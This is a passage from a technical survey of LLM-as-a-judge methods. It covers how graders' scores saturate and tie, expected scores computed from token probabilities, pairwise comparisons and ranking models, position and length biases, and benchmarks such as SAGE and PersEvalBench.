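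Tau-b can fall even when the new scores contain more information. Suppose people rank one item above the other in each of 100 pairs, and a grader orders 45 pairs correctly, orders 15 wrongly and gives tied scores in 40. Tau-b is 30/√(60 × 100) = 0.39. If the expected score then orders 55% of the tied pairs correctly, tau-b falls to 0.34. Tau-b rises only if the expected score orders at least 61% of those pairs correctly. A drop in tau-b is therefore compatible with only a small improvement.

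### Accuracy on tied pairs

A more direct test is whether the expected score picks the better response when ordinary scores tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran this test on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and, from MT-Bench, 1,132 pairs on which all the human judges agreed. They counted a correct order as 1 and a tie as one half.

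Across four models and several prompt formats, the expected score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table shows RewardBench results for graders that scored each response separately, without explaining the score first.

| Grader and scale | Ties, most probable score | Accuracy, most probable score | Accuracy, expected score | Accuracy of expected score on tied pairs |
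|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 1 to 9 | 17% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, 1 to 99 | 20% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 9 | 35% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 to 99 | 24% | 72.0% | 79.3% | 70% |

Nearly all of the gain came from tied pairs. For GPT-4o on the shorter scale, 17% of pairs were tied, and raising accuracy on them from 50% to 72% accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. On pairs whose most probable scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. On MT-Bench, the expected score was right on 62% to 71% of the tied pairs.

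The longer scale didn't reduce GPT-4o's ties, probably because the model tends to give round numbers. When it explained its scores on MT-Bench, multiples of 5 had an average probability of 3.6% each, compared with 0.2% for each number next to one. Together, the 19 multiples of 5 below 100 had about 68% of the probability.

Expected scores vary continuously, so exact ties should be rare. Wang, Zhang and Choi also rounded them to whole numbers. With GPT-4o, this left 16% of pairs tied on the 9-point scale and 3% on the 99-point scale, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%. On the 3% that tied, the unrounded expected score was right only 53% of the time, so for this grader, a difference of less than one point out of 99 was almost no help in identifying the better response.

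Breaking ties can also worsen results on some measures. If a correct winner has a squared error of 0, a tie 0.25 and a wrong winner 1, declaring a winner in every tied pair lowers the average error only if more than 75% of the choices are right. No figure in the last column is that high. With rounded scores, the longer scale raised GPT-4o's squared error from 0.109 to 0.127 even though its accuracy improved. A developer can avoid this problem by treating a small difference in expected score as weak evidence.

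### Reasoning before the score

Many grading prompts ask for an explanation before the score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the distribution of probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060.

This is probably because the score depends on the text before it. Once the model has written that an answer contains a serious error, a low score is almost certain. The model might have written a more favourable explanation instead, but the final probabilities don't reflect that possibility.

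Explanations reduced the accuracy of Llama's expected scores from 79.3% to 72.7%. They also reduced ties in its most probable scores from 35% to 27%, but the accuracy of those scores fell from 72.2% to 69.6%.

The accuracy of GPT-4o's expected scores changed much less, from 88.0% to 87.4% on RewardBench, and was slightly higher with explanations on MT-Bench. The experiment used short explanations and older models, so it doesn't show how long reasoning affects the accuracy of current graders.

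### TrustJudge

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that an expected score can preserve information that the most probable score loses. The proof uses pairs of distributions like those in the museum example. In each pair, the distributions have the same most probable score, with the remaining probability on one other score. If the amount of remaining probability differs, the expected scores differ too.

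The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. Other pairs have the same expected score but different most probable scores. For example, a grader might be certain of a 4 for one answer and give another a 60% chance of a 5, a 20% chance of a 3 and a 20% chance of a 2. Both expected scores are 4, but the most probable scores are 4 and 5. The proof also concerns the grader's probabilities, which may not match people's judgments.

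TrustJudge asks for a score on a 100-point scale, averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to a five-point scale. The published formula applies the exponential function directly to the probabilities. If followed as written, it would pull every score towards the middle and remove the ceiling without adding information. But the accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which avoids the problem.

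The main test measured consistency by having each grader score two responses separately and also compare them directly. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which the scores and the direct comparison disagree. The last column shows how often, on the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-checked reference score.

| Grader | Conflicts, ordinary score | Conflicts, G-Eval weighting | Conflicts, TrustJudge | TrustJudge closer to reference |
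|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 50.3% |

Most of the reduction in conflicts came from the kind of weighting G-Eval had already used. Some of it may come simply from breaking ties, because a tie in the scores counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner. If 20% of pairs tied in this way, breaking the ties at random would lower the conflict ratio by 10 percentage points, more than any reduction in the table.

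Agreement with the reference scores improved much less. With GPT-4o, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reference about half the time, and with the smallest Llama model it was usually further away. TrustJudge's advantage over G-Eval's weighting also depended on the task. In a separate test with three smaller graders, G-Eval had fewer conflicts in categories including science and the humanities, while TrustJudge had slightly fewer in coding, reasoning and writing.

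Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples for other models. A Llama model trained with the finer scores won 24.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of responses to instructions, compared with 20.9% for one trained with ordinary five-point scores. For a Qwen model, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8%. These gains suggest that the finer scores are useful, but the experiment changed both the scale and the weighting, so it doesn't separate their effects.

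### Ties and wrong orders

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 graders on 5,000 pairs of responses. GPT-4 had preferred one response in each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, but InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. The paper also reports how often the preferred response scored at least as high as the other, so the other columns below can be calculated.

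| Grader and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Preferred response lower | Correct when scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 84% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 52% |

Llama's main problem was ties, since it was usually right when it gave different scores. InternLM was barely better than chance even when its scores differed. With each tie counted as half right, Llama's accuracy rose from 71% to 75% on the longer scale. InternLM's stayed at about 51%, even though the longer scale halved its ties.

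Girrbach and colleagues then compared three alternatives. The first was the expected score on a 10-point scale. The second was the probability that the grader would answer "yes" when asked whether the response was good. The third was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the grader's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs. For ordinary ratings, ties were broken at random.

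| Grader | Rating from 1 to 10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For the first three graders, the expected score improved accuracy by four to six percentage points but hardly changed their average Pearson correlation with reference ratings of single responses, which stayed at about 0.6. A change from 5 to 4.8 can decide which of two similar responses scores higher, but it has little effect on a correlation across good and bad responses.

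The gain was larger when there were many responses to rank. Girrbach and colleagues collected 22 models' answers to 1,000 prompts and compared the graders' rankings with GPT-5-mini's. Using the expected score raised Llama's Spearman correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48.

Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, failed with the first two alternatives because it didn't follow the new prompts. Probes recovered useful information from it, but they need training data and access to the model's activations. The choice of training data also mattered, as Phi-4's correlation with GPT-5-mini's rankings was 0.43 with one set and 0.33 with another.

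The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, so these scores remained saturated even though they were continuous. Girrbach and colleagues point out that developers can stretch or shift such scores without changing their order. Stretching makes small differences easier to see in a histogram, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Combining and training graders

Two methods from 2026 use labelled examples to make better use of the graders' probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the distributions of six small graders before calculating an expected score. A trained component sets each grader's weight for each answer. The method then takes a weighted geometric mean of the graders' probabilities for each score, so a score keeps a high probability only if several graders support it.

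If one grader assigns equal probabilities to scores of 4 and 5, and another assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, an equally weighted geometric mean gives 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling, for an expected score of 4.25. Averaging the graders' two expected scores would give 4.3. JudgeMoE also sharpens the combined distribution, which moves the result slightly closer to 4.

On ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six graders were weighted equally. The best single grader averaged 0.341, but its difference from JudgeMoE was not statistically significant. With six more combinations included, JudgeMoE's correlation was higher than the best single grader's by 0.039 on average, and higher in 12 of the 16. The difference across all 16 was statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.018), but some combinations share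 data, so they are not independent.

These gains come partly from learning which graders to trust, so they don't measure the benefit of breaking ties. JudgeMoE's comparison of inputs better isolates the value of probabilities. With only the graders' most probable scores as input, the average correlation was 0.263. Adding the expected scores raised it to 0.367, and more detailed summaries of the probabilities raised it only to 0.378.

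*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader's expected score directly. The grader is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that grades proposed proof steps in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It writes a critique, then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for logic, fit with the current stage of the proof, and clarity.

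Experts gave the training examples fractional scores. Ordinary training on whole numbers treats 3.6 and 4.4 the same, because both round to 4. Expected Value Alignment adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's expected score and the expert's score. For a target of 3.8, the penalty is lowest for distributions that average 3.8, such as 80% on 4 and 20% on 3.

On 400 test examples, the new method's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.824 with expert scores, compared with 0.725 for the same base model trained to write whole-number scores. Accuracy at ranking a correct proposal above a flawed one rose from 78.5% to 84.6%. The new method changed both the training and how the score was read. Calculating expected scores from the model trained to write whole numbers would show how much each change contributed.

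A model with a separate numerical output had a slightly smaller squared error for logic (0.312 compared with 0.334) but ranked fewer pairs correctly (81.2%). It also wrote no critique.

### Distributions with almost no spread

Expected scores help little when nearly all the probability is on one score. If a grader gives a 5 a probability of 0.999 and a 4 a probability of 0.001, the rescaled expected score is 0.99975. This is no longer exactly 1, but scores like it are still saturated.

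Wang, Song and colleagues still found a noticeable number of ties with TrustJudge, even when they counted only exactly equal scores as ties.

### Numbers split over several tokens

The calculation can also be badly wrong if the program reads the wrong token. Ji and colleagues explain that a model may write 3.8 as three tokens, so the probability of the first digit isn't the probability of the whole number. The same problem affects a 10 if the model writes it as 1 followed by 0.

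If such a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a score of 10 and 0.2 to a score of 9, the expected score is 9.8. A program that reads only the first digit counts the 10 as a 1 and returns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so excellent answers get low scores.

This may explain Qwen3 14B's poor expected scores on the 10-point scale, since Qwen models split numbers into single digits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the result to badly calibrated probabilities instead. A simple check would be to repeat the test on a 1-to-9 scale, where every score has one digit.

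Longer scales work if every score is a single token. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses GPT-4o's probabilities for the whole numbers from 0 to 100, each of which is a single token. If a model splits a score into two tokens, the program can multiply the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, but this takes extra computation.

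### Hidden probabilities and repeated sampling

Some services don't return probabilities, and others return only the largest ones. TrustJudge's experiments used the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so at most 20 of its 100 possible scores had a known probability. The missing scores matter little if they are very unlikely.

Repeated sampling can substitute for the grader's probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities when Liu, Iter and colleagues tested it, so they generated 20 scores for each answer and averaged them. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses 20 samples for this purpose.

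Averaging 20 sampled scores gives only a rough estimate of the grader's expected score. If the grader gives an answer a 5 with probability 0.98, all 20 samples are 5s in 67% of cases, and the average is exactly 5. If it gives a second answer a 5 with probability 0.99, both averages are exactly 5 in 55% of cases. When the true expected scores are 4.9 and 4.8, and only 4s and 5s are possible, 20 samples per answer produce a tie 12% of the time and the wrong order another 13%. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples.

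When a grader explains its scores, averaging over several sampled runs has an advantage. Each run can produce a different explanation, and the probabilities after a single explanation leave out that variation. Ji and colleagues found that randomly sampled critiques sometimes changed the score, and they generated the most probable text instead. They mention averaging over several critiques as an option that takes more computation.

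### Tie-breaking that may be noise

As with finer scales, expected scores can put tied answers in the same order every time without that order reflecting their quality.

Human comparisons of the tied answers are again the most direct check, but they need a fairly large sample. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 60% is only just distinguishable from chance. Grouping the pairs by the difference in their expected scores shows how large the difference must be to be reliable, though each group needs enough pairs.

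A tie tolerance can then remove the unreliable differences. Wang, Song and colleagues recommend a small tolerance for TrustJudge, although they designed the method partly to avoid ties.

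## Replacing overall scores with harder criteria or direct comparisons

Finer scales and probabilities don't help when a grader assigns almost all the probability to the top score for nearly every answer. An evaluator can instead check answers against a demanding list of points they should contain, or show the grader two answers and ask which is better.

### Nearly perfect scores for eight models

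*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at ServiceNow, a business-software company. The researchers wanted to choose a language model for summarising documents, but the scores from their grader, GPT-4.1, were too close together to help. It had rated each summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and absence of hallucination (invented content).

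Eight models summarised 445 contracts, and their average hallucination scores differed by only 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 445 contracts, that is about the same as ten summaries each losing 0.1.

Five models also summarised research papers, government reports and patents from three public datasets. Every average hallucination score was at least 9.972 out of 10. If the grader used only whole numbers, at least 97% of each model's summaries got a 10. In tests on screenshots in ten languages, the averages ranged from 9.95 to 10.00.

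These scores may be right, since a model that has the source in front of it may rarely invent anything.

### A fixed list of facts, questions and attributes

Fahimi and colleagues propose a method called the Semantic Scaffold. GPT-4.1 reads the source once and lists the facts it contains, the questions it answers, and the attributes of the people, products and other entities it mentions. GPT-4.1 labels each fact and question as a main point, a supporting detail or "other", which doesn't count. It then checks every summary against the same list.

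Ragas' faithfulness ignores omissions, but here leaving out a main point lowers the score. The formulas are:

fact score = (main facts included / main facts in the source) × (1 − supporting facts included / supporting facts in the source)

question score = (main questions answered / main questions in the source) × (1 − supporting questions answered / supporting questions in the source)

entity score = attributes preserved / attributes in the source

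One source is a screenshot of the camera settings in Windows, with four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary by one of ServiceNow's own models includes two main facts and one supporting fact, so its fact score is 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary includes more of both kinds, with three main facts and two supporting ones, but gets a lower score of 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25.

The entity score reverses the ranking of the two summaries. ServiceNow's model preserved four of the nine attributes and scored 0.44, while GPT-4o scored 0.67.

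### A new floor

A summary with all four main facts and all three supporting facts gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same as a summary with no facts. Fahimi and colleagues intend this penalty because they consider a text that repeats every detail a paraphrase, not a summary. They advise against using the fact score alone for documents such as clinical trial protocols, where details matter.

A zero is most likely for short sources. If a summary includes each supporting fact independently with probability 0.5, it includes all of them 12.5% of the time when there are three, but 50% of the time when there is only one. If the source has no supporting facts, the formula divides by zero. Contracts typically yield 60 to 100 facts, so a summary will hardly ever include every supporting fact.

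### Does the wider range help?

Fahimi and colleagues conclude that the new scores again distinguish between models, because the scores' ranges on the contracts were 0.32 to 0.48. But one model, GPT-4o, accounts for much of this spread. Readers can calculate the last column from the published averages.

| Score on the contracts | Range, eight models | Range without GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic hallucination | 0.002 | 0.002 or less |
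| Holistic understandability | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Holistic faithfulness | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Holistic completeness | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Fact score | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Question score | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Entity score | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The new scores also measure what a summary covers, not whether it is faithful to the source. When Fahimi and colleagues measured faithfulness fact by fact, the eight averages were still between 0.95 and 1.00. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness score and by far the lowest coverage.

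The closest holistic equivalent to the fact and question scores is completeness, which ranked all eight models in the same order apart from a tie between two Gemini models. Fahimi and colleagues warn that a team relying on holistic scores would overlook GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that led on the new scores. But GPT-4.1-mini also had the highest completeness score, 0.89, so on this dataset the team could have reached the same decision by looking at completeness separately.

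A wider range of scores doesn't necessarily distinguish models better, because noise may grow too. If the fact scores of single contracts had a standard deviation of 0.2, two models' averages would have to differ by about 0.026 for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Four of the eight models had fact scores between 0.41 and 0.43, so their order could be due to chance.

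Summary length is another possible explanation, since a longer summary has room for more attributes. Fahimi and colleagues list length normalisation, interval estimates and a comparison with human preferences as future work.

Their results for 235 screenshots, which include summaries written by people, give a reason to want that comparison. Among nine sets of summaries, the human ones came last on the question score and eighth on the fact and entity scores. Fahimi and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't trying to preserve every attribute. The human summaries may not be the best, but if readers prefer them, the new scores rank the summaries wrongly.

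In another experiment, scores spread out for a bad reason. Five models each had to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words, and their average hallucination scores fell from nearly 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0. Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and found that the grader had compared each one with a much longer reference text and treated missing details as a sign of unsupported claims. Invented content was not the main cause of the low scores.

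### From wins to a ranking

In a direct comparison, the grader compares two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. If two of the museum's answers would both score 1, the grader can still choose the one that also gives the time of last entry.

The simplest way to rank systems is by win rate, the share of comparisons that each one wins. The Bradley-Terry model instead estimates a strength s for each system. The probability that system A beats system B is

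e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

If A beats B 75% of the time, A's strength is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. A new system that beats A 75% of the time gets a strength about 1.1 higher than A's, so the scale has no upper limit.

Win rates can also reach a ceiling, however. If system A wins every comparison with system B, the best-fitting gap in strength is infinite, as in the Rasch model, so the evaluator has to compare both with systems of intermediate strength to estimate the gap.

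### When two answers are nearly equal

If two answers are equally good, the correct result is a tie, but graders rarely choose one in a direct comparison. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions and differed only in style. When scoring answers separately, four graders gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt offered that option. This test favours saturated graders, because a grader that gave every answer the top score would tie every pair and look perfect.

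Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from a conversation benchmark and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites changed the grader's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored the answers separately.

The order of the answers can also affect a comparison, and so can their length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four graders compare summaries of 200 science news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the time, but 57% when the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length.

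They then showed each pair in both orders and required the grader to choose a winner. The winner changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the prompt layout. The graders usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt, so they weren't choosing at random, which would have changed the winner in 50% of pairs.

An evaluator can treat such a reversal as a tie, but ties are the problem that comparisons were supposed to solve. With the least stable grader, more than half of the pairs would tie. Zarei and colleagues allowed the grader to answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion, which reduced the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. They measured only consistency, so the remaining preferences may still differ from people's.

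### Consistency in the SAGE study

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test of graders' consistency that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, a single model wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. For each question, the grader compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders and may declare a tie.

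A pair counts as unstable if the two results don't match, including when only one is a tie. Feng and colleagues also had each grader score every answer twice, and checked whether the answer with the higher average score won the direct comparison. The table shows selected results.

| Grader | Unstable pairs, easy | Unstable pairs, hard | Scores match comparisons, easy | Scores match comparisons, hard |
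|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 69% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% | 70% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% | 62% | 40% |
| People | 15% | 33% | not tested | not tested |

The figures for people come from 20 graduate-level annotators and a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people as well as the effect of order.

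GPT-5 Chat had the highest match rate of the 13 models on both versions, but only 42% on the hard one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the rates are low because graders have a poorly calibrated sense of absolute quality. Ties are probably another reason, since noise alone doesn't easily explain rates between 20% and 42%. Two unrelated methods that always chose a winner would agree about half the time. But if 60% of pairs had equal scores and the direct comparison always chose a winner, the match rate could not exceed 40%.

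The match rate also doesn't show which method is right. Llama 3.1 8B was the least stable of the 13 models in direct comparisons on the hard version, yet its scores matched its comparisons more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

A second measure counts how many of the 30 results for a question would have to change to give a consistent ranking of the six answers. The average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version. Each unstable pair requires at least one change, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1, so circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) added little. Zarei and colleagues similarly found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries where every preference was stable.

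Fixed criteria made comparisons somewhat more consistent. The share of unstable pairs fell by 16% when the grader wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair.

### Which format agrees better with people

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested direct comparisons and separate scores on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Averaged over 11 open models, direct comparisons matched people's choices 72.3% of the time and separate scores 67.8%.

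On one dataset, scoring answers separately was more accurate than comparing them directly (65.0% versus 61.7%). Each pair in this dataset has a correct answer and a worse one designed to look appealing, so the result fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that style affects comparisons more than separate scores. Accuracy on this dataset rose to 71.5% when the grader listed each answer's faults before comparing the answers.

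Giving the grader a good answer to compare against mattered more than the choice of format. Average accuracy in direct comparisons rose to 79.1% when graders had a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. All 11 graders were weaker than GPT-4o, so the gap between formats may differ for current models.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values when scoring responses from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. In direct comparisons, only 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied but one response had a higher reference score, and direct comparison chose that response 78.5% of the time. The reference scores came with the dataset, so this doesn't establish agreement with people.

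*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows that comparisons can also introduce errors. It tests whether graders can tell when a response uses a user's history appropriately. When graders scored responses from 1 to 5, the better response scored higher in 63.0% of 403 pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in 1.1%. Direct comparison picked the better response in 89.0% of pairs and the worse one in most or all of the rest. If each tie counts as half right, scoring is 81% accurate, and the advantage of direct comparison shrinks from 26 percentage points to 8.

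An evaluator can also combine comparisons with detailed criteria. In *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), the grader compares two pieces of code on each criterion separately, splits tied criteria into finer ones, and discards verdicts that change when the order of the two pieces is swapped. A final step weighs the remaining verdicts. This method agreed with human preferences 66.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a single overall comparison by the same model. Methods that scored each response separately against generated criteria reached 47.5% to 55.0%. Some of CriterAlign's gain comes from guidance based on examples of human choices rather than from the criteria.

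### No absolute standard, and many more comparisons

A direct comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use. If one answer about a museum gets the price wrong and another gets both the price and the opening time wrong, the first wins but would still mislead a visitor. Bradley-Terry strengths have the same limitation. Adding 10 to every system's strength leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so only the differences between strengths are meaningful.

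The number of grader calls also grows quickly with the number of answers. Scoring n answers to a question takes n calls, but comparing every pair in both orders takes n(n − 1). For SAGE's six answers per question, that is 30 calls instead of 6, or 19,500 for all 650 questions.

Many benchmarks reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every system with a single one, called the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 models and 750 prompts in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. Judging every pair of models on every prompt takes 173,250 comparisons per grader, while using one anchor takes about 16,000.

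A very strong or very weak anchor creates a new saturation problem. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about the order of the other 21. The ranking's Kendall correlation with the one based on all pairs was 0.82 with o3 as the anchor and 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Correlations with a human ranking were lower and also depended on the anchor, from 0.32 with o3 to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B.

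A developer can also save calls by scoring all the answers first and comparing only those that tie. The *PersEvalBench* figures imply that this method would have chosen the right response in at least 88% of pairs. With six answers per question and the same tie rate, it would take about 17 calls instead of 30, and the scores would still show whether the winning answer was any good.
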